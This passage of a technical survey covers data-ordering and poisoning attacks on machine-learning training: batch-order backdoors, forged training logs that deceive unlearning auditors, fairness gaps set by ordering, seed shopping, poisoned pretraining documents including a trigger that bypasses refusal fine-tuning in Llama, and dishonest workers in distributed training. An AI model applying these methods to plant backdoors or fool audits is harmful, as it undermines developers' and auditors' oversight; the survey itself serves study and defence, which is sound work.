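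An attacker also has more freedom with a large network than with the toy model, because ordinary pictures barely constrain how a classifier should respond to a pattern that none of them contains. In the toy model, the six numbers fully determine the best guess.

### Backdoors in an image classifier

Shumailov and colleagues tested the attack on VGG16, a 16-layer image network, with ResNet-18 as the surrogate. They used two triggers, each affecting 30% of the image. One is a flag-like pattern spread over the whole image, and the other is nine white lines across the top. The table gives the percentage of CIFAR-10 test images containing the trigger that the network assigned to the attacker's target class, with the standard deviation across target classes.

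| Training | Batches of 32 | Batches of 64 | Batches of 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 10.9 ± 1.5 | 9.8 ± 1.3 | 10.0 ± 2.3 |
| Altered pictures and labels | 99.7 ± 0.2 | 99.6 ± 0.2 | 99.7 ± 0.4 |
| Flag, access to the model | 91.0 ± 13.0 | 77.1 ± 17.0 | 69.5 ± 20.7 |
| Flag, surrogate only | 56.3 ± 19.6 | 48.8 ± 23.3 | 68.1 ± 18.6 |
| White lines, access to the model | 33.9 ± 7.4 | 25.0 ± 3.8 | 21.8 ± 4.5 |
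| White lines, surrogate only | 17.6 ± 3.7 | 16.6 ± 4.8 | 16.2 ± 4.0 |

The flag results are far above the 10% that normal training gives, so seed variation doesn't explain them. The white-lines trigger is much weaker, and with only a surrogate it barely beats normal training.

The paper's headline success rates are 91% with access to the model and 68% without, but they come from different batch sizes. Losing access lowers the success rate by 35 percentage points with batches of 32 and hardly at all with batches of 128. With access, the success rate falls steadily as batches grow, as the theory predicts. With a surrogate and the flag, it falls and then rises, which may be chance given how much the target classes differ.

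The backdoors reduced accuracy on clean pictures only slightly. With batches of 32, the network scored 78.5% after the flag attack, compared with 79.6% after normal training and 73.3% after training on altered data. A trainer who looked only at test accuracy would have no reason to suspect an attack.

It's less clear how long the attack has to last. The main text describes up to 20 chosen batches per 50,000 ordinary examples for ten epochs, followed by 80 more chosen batches. An appendix gives 90 instead of 80, and the caption to the results describes ten normal epochs followed by 10 chosen batches. Shumailov and colleagues say that most models needed only three to five chosen batches. If so, about 100 to 160 pictures would be enough at the smallest batch size, and an attacker might not need to repeat any of them within an epoch. But the experiments allowed repeats, so they don't establish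 that an order-only attacker could plant a backdoor.

It is also unclear what the network learned. Shumailov and colleagues describe the method as controlling the model's decision when it makes a mistake on inputs far from its training data. A picture with a large flag pattern over it is such an input. Batches that imitate "triggered pictures labelled as cats" may simply contain many cats, or pictures that are easy to confuse with cats. The network might then learn to answer "cat" whenever it is unsure.

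The surrogate results fit this explanation. ResNet-18 and VGG16 have different parameters, so a match between gradients in one network doesn't directly carry over to the other, but something about the chosen pictures, such as their mix of classes, probably does. Training on batches picked only for their labels would help to settle the question, as would testing the backdoored network with a different pattern of the same size. If the second pattern worked as well as the first, the attacker would have changed the model's default answer without planting a specific trigger.

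### Single pictures and text

To test batch-order poisoning, Shumailov and colleagues trained four networks normally for ten epochs, then fed them 95 batches chosen to make them assign one random picture to a target class. ResNet-18 and VGG-11 did so after three to five batches, MobileNet after about ten, and VGG-16 after about 50. None of the networks trained on an altered copy of the picture.

This is weaker evidence than the backdoor results. Some pictures are easy to make a network misclassify because they lie close to the boundary between two classes, so a single random picture gives little idea of how hard the attack would be on a typical one. The networks also lost up to 10% of their accuracy, which a trainer might notice.

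The method also worked on a small text classifier, with a string of 50 commas as the trigger. With batches of 32, the trigger produced the target class 69% of the time when the attacker had access to the model and 58% with a surrogate, compared with 16% after normal training. With batches of 128, the rates fell to 5% and 3%, compared with 0.2% after normal training. Shumailov and colleagues caution that these numbers are specific to the classifier's architecture, which averages the representations of all the words in a text. Modern language models work very differently.

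The image and text experiments both end with a series of batches the attacker chose, so they don't show how much of the effect would remain if ordinary training continued afterward.

### Using the same search to deceive an auditor

After training, a dishonest model owner can use the same search to lie about which data the model was trained on. Suppose someone asks a company to delete a photograph and its influence on a model, as European privacy law may require. Retraining the model without the photograph would be honest but expensive. The company could instead keep the model and rewrite the training log.

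Such a log records the parameters before and after each step, together with the batch. An auditor checks a step by recomputing it and measuring how far the result is from the recorded parameters. Small differences are normal, because computers round numbers and may add them in a different order each time. To forge the log, the company replaces every batch that contained the photograph with one that doesn't contain it but gives nearly the same update.

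Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, introduced this attack and took the search method from the data-ordering work. They also proved that large batches make forging easier. If $\sigma^2$ is the total variance of a single example's update, a batch of $b$ examples gives an update further than $\epsilon$ from the mean with probability at most

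$$\frac{\sigma^2}{b\,\epsilon^2}$$

As the batches grow, all their updates crowd around the mean and almost any batch can stand in for any other.

Larger batches also make backdoors harder to plant, because their gradients tend to be closer to the mean and an attacker planting a backdoor wants an unusual one. A forger has to match an ordinary gradient, which is probably near the mean, so a trainer who switches to larger batches to defend against backdoors also makes the log easier to forge.

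Thudi and colleagues forged training steps for LeNet-5 on the MNIST digits with errors below $10^{-4}$, and about $10^{-6}$ with batches of 1,000. The error stayed below $10^{-4}$ even when they drew every replacement from a pool of only 1,000 images, so a forger could in principle deny having used the other 59,000 training images. Thudi and colleagues concluded that only an auditable training process, not a model's parameters or log, can prove that the model has unlearned data.

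Kong and colleagues applied the idea to membership inference, in which an outsider tests whether a model was trained on a particular example. They wanted to let the model's owner produce a forged log for any example on demand. Searching for replacement batches separately for each example would take too long, so they reused the same batches across many examples. In one calculation, this was over 1,600 times faster. When they chose the best of 200 batches at each step, they reported valid denials for at least 98.8% of MNIST examples and 87.8% of CIFAR-10 examples.

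"Valid" is a fairly lenient standard here. It means that the forged parameters were close to the original ones and that membership tests gave the same answers for both models. The differences could still be larger than rounding errors.

Kong and colleagues also proved that some examples are impossible to deny. In logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, an example's gradient is a multiple of the example. If a subspace contains every example but one, no other example can match that one's gradient when each batch holds a single example. This is the same obstacle as in the $(x, 2x)$ case, and it makes unusual data, whose owners may have the most reason to object, the hardest to deny.

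Forgery is easiest when the dataset contains near-duplicates. *zkUnlearner* (Wang, Wu et al., 2025) points out that if the dataset contains a second copy of the photograph, the forger can swap one copy for the other. Letting outsiders verify that the batches were chosen at random would not prevent this.

### Why exact forging is much harder

The case for forging depends on how much error an auditor should accept. Baluta, Nikolic and colleagues (2023) argued that an auditor should accept no error, because computer arithmetic is deterministic if the auditor has the original seeds, software and hardware. *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* gives conditions under which no other set of examples could have produced a training step. A program can check these conditions efficiently, and they held at every saved step in the experiments. In a talk about the work, Baluta proposed using such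 a test to settle copyright lawsuits over training data.

However, auditors often don't have the original hardware. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024) therefore measured how large honest errors are. At standard 32-bit precision, recomputing a step changed the parameters by at most about $10^{-6}$, and often by much less. Forging a whole batch gave errors at least 10,000 times as large as the honest ones. Even with bfloat16, a less precise format common in training, the forging errors were about 100 times as large as the honest ones.

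Replacing one example in a batch is easier, because the others stay the same. With bfloat16 and batches of 100, the errors ranged from no larger than those from honest training to nearly 100,000 times as large, depending mainly on the loss of the example being replaced. If the model already handles an example well, its gradient is close to zero, so another easy example can replace it with little error. Few examples are easy early in training, but a forger has to replace the example in every epoch, including the first.

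The auditor's tolerance is hard to set because honest error depends on the hardware. On one graphics card, Suliman and colleagues saw honest errors of about $10^{-8}$ for LeNet, small enough that even Thudi and colleagues' best forgeries would stand out. But when they moved a run to a different model of card, the honest error rose to as much as $10^{-6}$. A tolerance that allows for this also allows a forger larger errors.

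Suliman and colleagues also asked whether a forger could do better by inventing examples. For fully connected networks and batches of one, they proved that no two different examples have the same gradient. For larger batches, exact solutions can exist, and there are infinitely many if the batch is large enough relative to the first hidden layer. But these solutions are lists of arbitrary numbers, and the researchers found no efficient way to get images with whole pixel values from 0 to 255. They conjecture that finding such images may be computationally infeasible.

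### What this means for backdoors

These rebuttals don't refute the backdoor results. A forger's error has to be small enough to be mistaken for rounding error, but nobody checks how closely the backdoor attacker's batch matches the poisoned one it imitates. If one genuine batch moves the model only part of the way toward the backdoor, the attacker can supply another.

The experiments cast doubt on the claim by Shumailov and colleagues that an attacker can introduce arbitrary behaviours into any model trained with SGD. If 200 or 300 random batches can't accurately reproduce the update of an ordinary batch, they are even less likely to reproduce an unusual one. According to Suliman and colleagues, another group tried to steer a randomly initialised network to chosen parameters by ordering genuine batches, and found this unlikely to succeed. The experiments support the narrower claim that an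 attacker can push a model towards one wrong answer on inputs unlike its training data.

The difficulty of forging also helps a trainer who suspects a backdoor. Malicious code could train the model on a chosen batch but log the original random one. If the trainer has saved the parameters before and after that step, they could detect the swap by recomputing the step from the logged batch, because two unrelated batches almost never give updates that agree to within rounding error.

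The attacker could instead record the chosen batches truthfully and hope that nobody examines them. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) concludes that batches selected to forge a gradient have unusual distributions that statistical tests can detect. Batches selected for a backdoor may be even easier to detect, since their gradients have to differ from those of normal training, but three to five batches would give such a test little data.

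## The weight of the last batches in fairness, seed choice and poisoning

In the clean-data backdoor experiments, the attacker's batches came last, so no ordinary training followed to undo their effect. Later examples often influence the final model more than early ones, because each update partly overwrites the previous ones. The size of this difference depends on the learning rate, so an attacker who ignores the learning rate may choose a poor position for the batches.

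### How the learning rate weights each example

Take a single guess that moves a fraction $\eta_i$ of the way towards example $i$ at step $i$. After $T$ steps, the weight of example $i$ in the final guess is

$$w_i = \eta_i\prod_{j=i+1}^{T}(1-\eta_j)$$

The first factor is the size of the step on that example, and the product is the share of that step that remains after the later ones. The table shows the combined weight of the examples in different parts of a 1,000-example run.

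| Learning rate | First 20 examples | Last 100 examples | Last 20 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant at 0.01 | 0.001% | 63% | 18% |
| Falling in a straight line from 0.01 to zero | 0.1% | 5% | 0.2% |
| $1/t$ at step $t$ | 2% | 10% | 2% |

With a constant learning rate, the last tenth of the data has almost two thirds of the weight. If the rate falls to zero, the last examples barely move the guess, and the most influential example comes about 320 steps before the end. The $1/t$ rate used in the two-cluster example weights all examples equally.

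Large language models behave similarly. Most developers train them with AdamW, a variant of SGD that also shrinks every parameter slightly at each step. In *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025) use a formula of the same form for AdamW, with $\eta_i\lambda$ in place of $\eta_i$, where $\lambda$ is the strength of the shrinking. They add a correction that further reduces the influence of early updates, because the model has changed a great deal since then.

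Researchers trained ten 610-million-parameter models for each learning-rate schedule, placing the same code-rich text in a different tenth of the run each time. The text helped most in the part of the run that an ordinary model remembered best, where the finished model had the lowest loss on its own training batches. When the learning rate dropped to 1% of its peak after 70% of training, the text helped most before the drop.

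The formula also accounts for a puzzling result with Meta's Llama 3 models. Finishing training with mathematics problems greatly improved the 8-billion-parameter model's score on them but did not improve the 405-billion-parameter model's. Bergsma and colleagues point out that the larger model took only about three steps on this data, while the learning rate fell from an already tiny value to zero.

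Other experiments also show that the effect of data's position in training depends on the learning rate. *Straight to Zero* (2025) reports that models overfit strongly to the end of their training data when the rate stays constant or falls only tenfold, but not when it falls to zero. In *How Learning Rate Decay Wastes Your Best Data in Curriculum-Based LLM Pretraining*, Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025) sorted text from worst to best. This order did much better than a random one at a constant rate, but its advantage shrank under the usual falling rates. *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) found that mathematical text worked best on its own at the end when the rate was constant. When the rate fell throughout this phase of training, the text worked better earlier, mixed with ordinary web text.

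An attacker who controls only the order of the data could make a model learn very little from certain documents by placing them last. With the straight-line schedule in the table, the last 1% of examples has only about 0.05% of the weight. The documents would still appear once, and the log would correctly record that the model trained on them. There seems to be no published attack of this kind, but the effect can happen by accident, as it did with the larger Llama 3 model.

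### Setting a fairness gap in one epoch

The best evidence that an attacker can steer a model with late data comes from research on fairness. Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, trained classifiers on three datasets:

- **ACSIncome**, survey records of 195,665 people in California, where the task is to predict who earns more than $50,000.
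- **ACSEmployment**, records of 378,817 people in California, where the task is to predict who has a job.
- **CelebA**, 202,599 photographs of celebrities, where the task is to tell who is smiling.

The classifier was a network with one hidden layer of 64 units, trained for 300 epochs. For the photographs, its inputs were features that a larger pretrained network had extracted.

Their main measure of unfairness, called average odds, compares men and women on two rates. For the income task, these are the share of high earners that the model labels correctly and the share of low earners that it wrongly labels as high earners. The measure is the average of the two differences, so zero means equal treatment.

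Ganesh and colleagues trained 50 networks in each of three set-ups, changing the data order, the initial weights, or both. Changing only the data order produced about as wide a range of fairness gaps as changing both. Changing only the initial weights produced a much narrower range. On ACSIncome, networks with the same data orders but different initial weights had gaps that rose and fell almost together from epoch to epoch, with an average correlation of 0.94. For networks with the same initial weights but different data orders, the correlation was 0.04. Results were similar on the other datasets.

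Overall performance varied much less than fairness, because most of the instability was in small groups. High-earning women were the smallest group in ACSIncome, and the share of them whose predictions changed during training was almost twice as large as in any other group. An attacker can therefore change how the model treats a small group without much effect on overall performance.

The gap also depended mainly on recent training. Ganesh and colleagues took 1,000 saved models from different runs and epochs and trained them all on the same sequence of batches. The models' gaps converged as this training went on, and one epoch of 1,070 batches removed most of the differences. Training on batches from the end of an unusually fair epoch made all the models fairer, while batches from the end of an unusually unfair epoch had the opposite effect.

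An attacker controls the gap by choosing what mix of people should fill the later part of an epoch and moving the surplus to the front, without dropping or repeating any records. Suppose a dataset has 200 high-earning and 600 low-earning women, and the attacker wants equal numbers at the end. They put 400 of the low earners first, which leaves 200 of each for the rest of the epoch.

Ganesh and colleagues trained already trained networks for one more epoch in orders of this kind. Ending the epoch with equal numbers of high- and low-earning women reduced the gap about as much as established methods for reducing bias. Ending it with three low earners for every high earner made the gap significantly wider than normal training, while overall accuracy stayed about the same.

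Two bias-reduction methods failed to prevent this. Reweighing gives more weight to under-represented combinations of group and label. It couldn't counter the hostile order, and when the researchers combined it with the balanced order, it overcorrected and produced a large bias against men. The other method adds an unfairness penalty to the loss. Because the penalty depends on the model's current behaviour, it limited the damage, but the gap still grew.

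This is stronger evidence for order-only attacks than the experiments with sorted losses. The attacker can choose a specific effect rather than cause general damage, and needs only the labels and group membership, not a surrogate model. More extreme mixtures widen the gap further but reduce accuracy somewhat, so the attack can probably produce a larger gap than ordinary seed variation does. But an attacker may prefer to stay within that variation, because a gap that some honest shuffles also produce doesn't prove tampering.

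The attack was tested on very small networks, and a learning rate close to zero in the final epoch should greatly weaken it. A trainer would see the gap by measuring fairness on held-out data, and the surplus at the front by logging the make-up of each batch.

### Ten rich men and ten poor women

The best-known illustration of an ordering attack puts the decisive data at the start of training rather than the end. A post on Light Blue Touchpaper, a Cambridge security blog, introduced the work of Shumailov and colleagues with the example of a company that wants a secretly sexist credit-scoring model. The company collects a representative dataset but starts training on ten rich men and ten poor women, and relies on "initialisation bias" to make the model sexist. Schneier on Security's *Manipulating Machine-Learning Systems through the Order of the Training Data* (2022) repeated the example.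 One commenter there asked for equally controversial data from the paper itself, whose experiments used pictures and news articles.

The evidence suggests that late data has more influence than early data. In the constant-rate example, the first 20 of 1,000 examples have almost no weight, while the last 20 have 18% of the total. Networks with very different histories still ended up with similar gaps after Ganesh and colleagues trained them on a common sequence. Many developers also start with a low learning rate and raise it gradually, which further reduces the weight of the first examples. Twenty people would fill less than a sixth of one of Ganesh and colleagues' batches of 128.

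Early conditions can still matter in a deep network because they may influence which of many solutions training finds. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) cites research showing that language models can retain a detectable trace of their training seed. But such a trace is a far weaker effect than a bias chosen by an attacker. The company in the story would do better to put its examples of rich men and poor women at the end of the final epoch, and to use many more than twenty of them.

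### Shopping for a seed

The weakest attacker who can affect the outcome controls only the seed. They train with many seeds and keep the result they like, so they can choose only among results that ordinary variation between seeds produces.

Trying more seeds brings diminishing returns. If the results follow a bell curve, the best of 100 seeds is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 10,000 is only 3.9. Picard (2021), in *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, tried 10,000 seeds on a small CIFAR-10 network, which took about 83 hours on one GPU. Accuracy averaged 90.02% and ranged from 89.01% to 90.83%. With pretrained networks on ImageNet, the best and worst of 50 seeds differed by less than half a percentage point.

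Much of this gain disappears on new data. Jordan split the CIFAR-10 test images into two halves and compared fully trained networks on both. The best network on the first half did no better than average on the second, and the top quarter of networks on the first half beat the average on the second by only 0.02 points. Picking the best seed can therefore raise a published benchmark score without making the model noticeably better.

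Some models vary more. The table applies the 2.5 figure for the best of 100 seeds to Jordan's standard deviations and gives the results in percentage points. The rows for true accuracy, meaning accuracy on unlimited new examples, assume the attacker can somehow measure it.

| Model and measure | Standard deviation | Gain from the best of 100 seeds |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 network, score on the test set | 0.15 | 0.4 |
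| CIFAR-10 network, true accuracy | 0.033 | 0.08 |
| ImageNet network, true accuracy on sketches | 0.26 | 0.6 |
| BERT-base language model after fine-tuning, true accuracy | 0.21 | 0.5 |
| BERT-large language model after fine-tuning, true accuracy | 2.08 | 5.2 |

These seeds control the initial weights and other random choices as well as the data order. The last row is also only a rough guide. Fine-tuning BERT-large is so unstable that test scores can differ by more than 15 points between runs, and a saboteur could keep one of the bad runs.

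In pretraining, by contrast, each extra seed requires a whole run and brings little benefit. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), three seeds of a 3-billion-parameter model averaged 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 points on a set of benchmarks. *PolyPythias* (2025) examined 50 pretraining runs of models with up to 410 million parameters and found them highly consistent, apart from a few outliers. Average scores may hide some differences, though. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) found that models from different seeds agree less reliably about rare words than about common ones, which resembles the instability of small groups in the fairness experiments.

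Seed shopping is much more effective for narrow aims. Jordan found that, across repeated runs, an error on one picture is almost independent of an error on another. About 64% of the networks misclassified one test picture and about 39% misclassified another, so roughly a quarter got both wrong. An attacker who wanted both errors would need to try about four seeds on average, and the attack would not show up in the overall accuracy. Getting errors on ten such pictures, each with a 40% chance of an error, would take about 9,500 seeds. A loan applicant close to the cut-off might be similarly vulnerable, while one whom nearly every run approves would be much safer.

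A dishonest trainer can also easily select a model for its fairness gap, and may need only one training run. Ganesh and colleagues found that the gaps at different epochs of a single run had almost the same distribution as the gaps across 200 separate runs. The trainer could save the model after each of the last 200 epochs and keep the one with the preferred gap. Public randomness can prevent trainers from choosing the seed, but they would also have to commit to a stopping point in advance to prevent this kind of selection.

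### Poisoned documents in a single pass

Large language models see most of their training text about once, so a document's position in the training order might matter more than in a run with hundreds of epochs. The most detailed evidence comes from attackers who can add poisoned documents, which is a stronger power than controlling the order. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on text that included a few randomly placed documents with a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. Models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger when there were 250 of these documents, but 100 were not enough. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

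Souly and colleagues resumed training a saved Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters so that they could study position and density with less compute. The backdoor in these experiments made the model switch from English to German after the trigger.

Souly and colleagues found that an attack needed more poisoned samples when they made up a larger share of each poisoned batch. The researchers filled 10%, 25% or 50% of a poisoned batch with poisoned text, and used such a batch at every step, every second step or every fifth. The spacing made little difference to the number of poisoned samples needed. They suggest that a model needs a certain number of separate updates on poisoned data, and a batch provides only one update however much poison it contains. They expect density to matter little in realistic attacks, where each batch would contain very few poisoned samples.

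The amount of clean text before the poison made no clear difference either. The researchers started poisoning after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 of the model's 143,000 training batches, using the same low learning rate each time. In all three cases, four fully poisoned batches gave a high success rate. With the model's original learning rates, it took about the same number of poisoned batches, although the results at the earliest point were noisier.

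The clean training that follows the poisoning matters more. It gradually weakened the backdoor, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps, so each further stretch removed less than the one before. Backdoors that started with nearly perfect success faded at different speeds depending on the density and spacing of the poison, but Souly and colleagues had only three such cases and drew no general rule from them. But early poisoning has an advantage for the attacker, because later clean training teaches the model to ignore phrases that merely resemble the trigger, which makes the backdoor harder to discover by accident.

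A backdoor from pretraining must also survive the fine-tuning that turns a raw model into an assistant. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned their poisoned Pythia model on examples that directly opposed the German answers, the backdoor almost vanished. But *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports that one kind of backdoor survived a full sequence of clean post-training in models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. Poison made up 0.1% of the data in those experiments, a far larger share than in the 250-document attack on the 13-billion-parameter model.

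### Whether control of the order saves poison

Souly and colleagues compared positions for the poisoned examples most directly in fine-tuning. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to refuse harmful requests unless the request contained a trigger, and placed the poisoned examples at the beginning of training, at the end or evenly throughout.

Spacing the poisoned examples evenly through training worked best. At a constant learning rate, placing them at the end worked about as well if there were at least 100, while placing them at the beginning was mostly ineffective because later clean training removed the backdoor. When the learning rate fell steadily, even spacing still worked, but placing them at the end also became ineffective, as one would expect from the batch weights under a straight-line schedule.

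One result doesn't fit this pattern. At a constant learning rate, 20 poisoned examples were enough to implant the backdoor at the beginning of fine-tuning but not at the end. Souly and colleagues have no good explanation, but suspect that clean fine-tuning had made the backdoor harder to learn. If so, the best position for poisoned examples depends partly on what the model has already learned, and a formula based only on the learning rate will sometimes be wrong.

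When Souly and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch languages, raising the learning rate sixteenfold cut the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success from 90 to 20. None of the changes in the poisoned examples' position reduced that number nearly as much compared with even spacing.

So far there is no evidence that controlling the order lowers the number of poisoned documents below what a random shuffle requires. This makes sense if the effect depends on the number of separate updates that contain poison. A random shuffle of 250 documents across many thousands of batches puts nearly every document in its own batch, so the number of such updates is already close to its maximum. An attacker who controlled the order could still avoid positions where the learning rate is almost zero or where a long stretch of clean training follows. They could also place one document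 in each of 250 consecutive batches shortly before the learning rate falls. Souly and colleagues didn't test that arrangement, and it might work with fewer poisoned documents. But someone who can only publish web pages is at little disadvantage from not knowing when the model will be trained on them, and a trainer can't rely on a random shuffle to dilute the poison.

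## Distributed workers that do not train on the data they were assigned

Large models train on many machines at once. Each machine is supposed to compute gradients on its assigned share of the data, but it could use other examples instead.

### Who enforces the assignment

In data-parallel training, every worker holds a copy of the model. At each step, a coordinator or a rule shared by all the workers assigns each worker part of the batch. Each worker returns the average gradient of its examples, and an aggregator combines the results into one update, usually by averaging them. If the shares are equal and the workers are honest, this average equals the gradient of the whole batch. But the aggregator receives only the gradients, so it can't easily determine which examples produced them.

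In a single firm's cluster, every worker runs the firm's code and uses a shared random seed to work out which part of the training data it is assigned. Usually nothing checks that the worker then trains on that part. But the firm controls the machines, so a worker normally departs from its assignment only because of a bug or an intruder.

In federated learning, participants such as hospitals or phone owners keep their data and send only model updates to a server. The server never sees the data, so it can't assign examples or check which ones were used. Each participant should sample at random from its own records, but the server can't distinguish a participant that trains on a chosen subset from one that has only those records.

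Open training over the internet accepts updates from strangers. Some projects limit the risk by admitting only approved participants. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports that INTELLECT-1 and Psyche Consilience did this. The project it describes trained a language model with 72 billion parameters and let anyone with suitable hardware join. It assigned data to each participant and loosely enforced the assignment with a statistical check.

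### What a worker gains by using genuine examples

Researchers call a worker Byzantine if it can send anything. Plain averaging gives such a worker full control of the update. It can make the average of $n$ gradients equal any vector $u$ by sending $nu$ minus the sum of the other workers' gradients.

A worker that only chooses among genuine examples has much less power than one that can send any gradient, because its gradient can't be more extreme than those of the examples themselves. But honest data could have produced the update it sends, so a filter that looks for strange gradients is unlikely to detect it.

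This worker also avoids two difficulties that Shumailov and colleagues' selection attacker faced. It doesn't have to train a surrogate, because it is given the current model to do its job. It can search for useful batches on its own hardware, without slowing a victim's machine.

The main limit on a worker that chooses its own training examples is that the other workers' data dilutes them. Shumailov and colleagues let the attacker choose at least 70% of each batch, whereas one worker in twenty controls only 5%. Souly and colleagues' poisoned documents worked despite heavy dilution, but they contained the backdoor's trigger, which clean examples lack. No one has tested whether an attacker can plant a backdoor by choosing a small share of clean examples.

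### Trimming the extremes

A robust aggregation rule replaces the plain average with a statistic that a few bad gradients can't move far. One of the simplest is the trimmed mean. For each parameter, the aggregator sorts the workers' values, discards the $f$ highest and the $f$ lowest, and averages the rest, where $f$ is the number of dishonest workers the rule is meant to tolerate.

In another example with the numbers 1 to 6, one of five workers is dishonest and the current guess is 3.5, which is the right answer. The honest workers draw {1, 4}, {2, 4}, {3, 5} and {3, 6}, so their gradients are 1, 0.5, −0.5 and −1, which average to zero. If the dishonest worker sends −100, the plain average is −20, and a learning rate of 0.1 moves the guess to 5.5. The trimmed mean with $f=1$ discards −100 and 1 and averages the other three gradients, which gives −0.33.

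The dishonest worker could get the same −0.33 by training on {4, 5}, an ordinary batch with a gradient of −1. Trimming removes the advantage of sending extreme values, but a worker can still push the result by choosing the right examples.

The table shows where the guess settles on average if the dishonest worker keeps doing this. In the "mixed data" columns, each honest worker draws two different numbers at random at every step. In the "separate data" columns, one of the four honest workers holds only 1s, another only 2s, the third only 5s and the fourth only 6s. The right answer is 3.5 in both cases.

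| Dishonest worker | Mixed data, plain average | Mixed data, trimmed | Separate data, plain average | Separate data, trimmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always sends −100 | 28.5 | 3.87 | 28.5 | 4.33 |
| Trains only on 6s | 4.00 | 3.87 | 4.00 | 4.33 |

Trimming helps slightly against the worker that trains only on 6s when the data are mixed, but does harm when they are separate. With separate data, trimming always discards the honest worker that holds the 1s, so that worker's data never affect the model.

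*Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves a general result of this kind for workers that follow the training procedure but hold wrongly labelled data, such as spam marked as legitimate email. If the honest workers' data differ enough from one another, plain averaging has a smaller error than the leading robust rules. The proof assumes a limit on how far a poisoned gradient can stray, so it doesn't cover a worker that sends −100.

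### Why honest differences can't be filtered out

With mixed data, a simple remedy is for each worker to send a running average of its recent gradients (its momentum) instead of the latest one. The honest values then bunch together, so a value that passes the trimming can't be far from the true gradient. This doesn't help with separate data, because the gradients from the worker with the 1s will always differ from those of the worker with the 6s.

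Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning*, made this precise for a class of problems somewhat broader than strongly convex ones. If $f$ of $n$ workers are corrupted, no method that relies on the workers' gradients can guarantee an error below the order of

$$\frac{f}{n}\cdot\frac{\zeta^2}{\mu}$$

where $\zeta^2$ limits how much the honest workers' gradients differ from one another, and $\mu$ measures how steeply the loss rises away from its minimum. The trimmed mean with momentum and a falling learning rate achieves an error of this order, even against Byzantine workers. If all the honest workers draw from the same distribution, $\zeta$ is zero and enough training removes the error.

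The proof relies on two situations that the server can't tell apart. Suppose four workers hold only zeros and a fifth holds only 4s. The right answer is the average over the honest workers, which is 0 if the fifth worker is lying and 1 if it is honest and one of the others is lying. Any answer the server gives is wrong by at least 0.5 in one of the two cases. An honest worker might have held the same data as the fifth, so the limit applies to an attacker who picks genuine examples as much as to one who invents them.

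More elaborate rules have the same weakness. The SMEA rule keeps the $n-f$ gradients that agree best and averages them. Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2025), in *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning*, show how attackers can make it discard honest workers' gradients. Suppose there are six workers, and two honest ones send 1 and two send −1, so the right average is 0. If the two dishonest workers both send 2, the four values that agree best are 1, 1, 2 and 2. The rule discards the two honest workers that sent −1 and returns 1.5. The attackers don't need an unusual value. If they both sent 1, the rule would discard the same two workers and return 1.

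Farhadkhani and colleagues' result concerns the training loss. Boudou and colleagues found that, on new data, the theoretical guarantees are worse under Byzantine attacks than under data poisoning. For convex losses with $f$ of $n$ workers corrupted, the extra sensitivity to a single training example is of order $f/(n-f)$ under poisoning. Under Byzantine attacks it is of order $\sqrt{f/(n-f)}$ when between a third and just under half of the workers are corrupted. The poisoners in this analysis fix their data before training starts. A worker that picks new examples at every step has more freedom, but unlike a Byzantine worker it still can't send arbitrary values.

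### Measured damage

*Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* (Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier, 2024) compared an attacker that could send arbitrary gradients with one that had to send labelled pictures. Both knew the current model, could recompute their contribution at every step, and controlled the same share of the contributions. The second attacker searched for pictures whose gradients imitated those sent by the first.

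The most effective method, Little is Enough, shifts the average honest gradient by a carefully chosen multiple of the honest gradients' standard deviation. The result stays close enough to the honest gradients to pass many filters. The table gives the best validation accuracy that a small image network reached on CIFAR-10 under this attack. Without an attack, the network reached 67.1% with Adam.

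| Training | Attacker's share | Arbitrary gradients | Crafted pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam, plain average | 1% | 10.2% | 66.3% |
| Adam, plain average | 20% | 10.2% | 62.1% |
| SGD, plain average | 1% | 10.2% | Three of four runs collapsed |
| SGD, Multi-Krum filter | 5% | 15.0% | Large drop |

Arbitrary gradients reduced the network to guessing in almost every case. The crafted pictures did so only sometimes, and never with Adam, which rescales each update. But they did slow training with Adam. When the attacker had a 20% share, the network took 22 epochs to reach its best accuracy, compared with 4 normally.

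Multi-Krum scores each gradient by its distance from its nearest neighbours and averages only the best-scoring ones. At a 5% share, it let through 91% of the pictures made to imitate Little is Enough, but almost none of those made to imitate a cruder attack meant to reverse the direction of training. This supports the idea that an attacker gains by staying within the spread of honest gradients. But passing the filter didn't guarantee damage, and Bouaziz and colleagues found that the filter made training more robust overall.

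They did not test an attacker who can only choose genuine examples. Such an attacker would probably do less harm, because the attack weakened each time they restricted it further, from any array of numbers to valid pictures, and then to pictures very close to real ones. The attacker also couldn't change the labels. A small, specific change to the model's behaviour is therefore a more realistic aim than wrecking the model.

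### Comparing assigned data with other data

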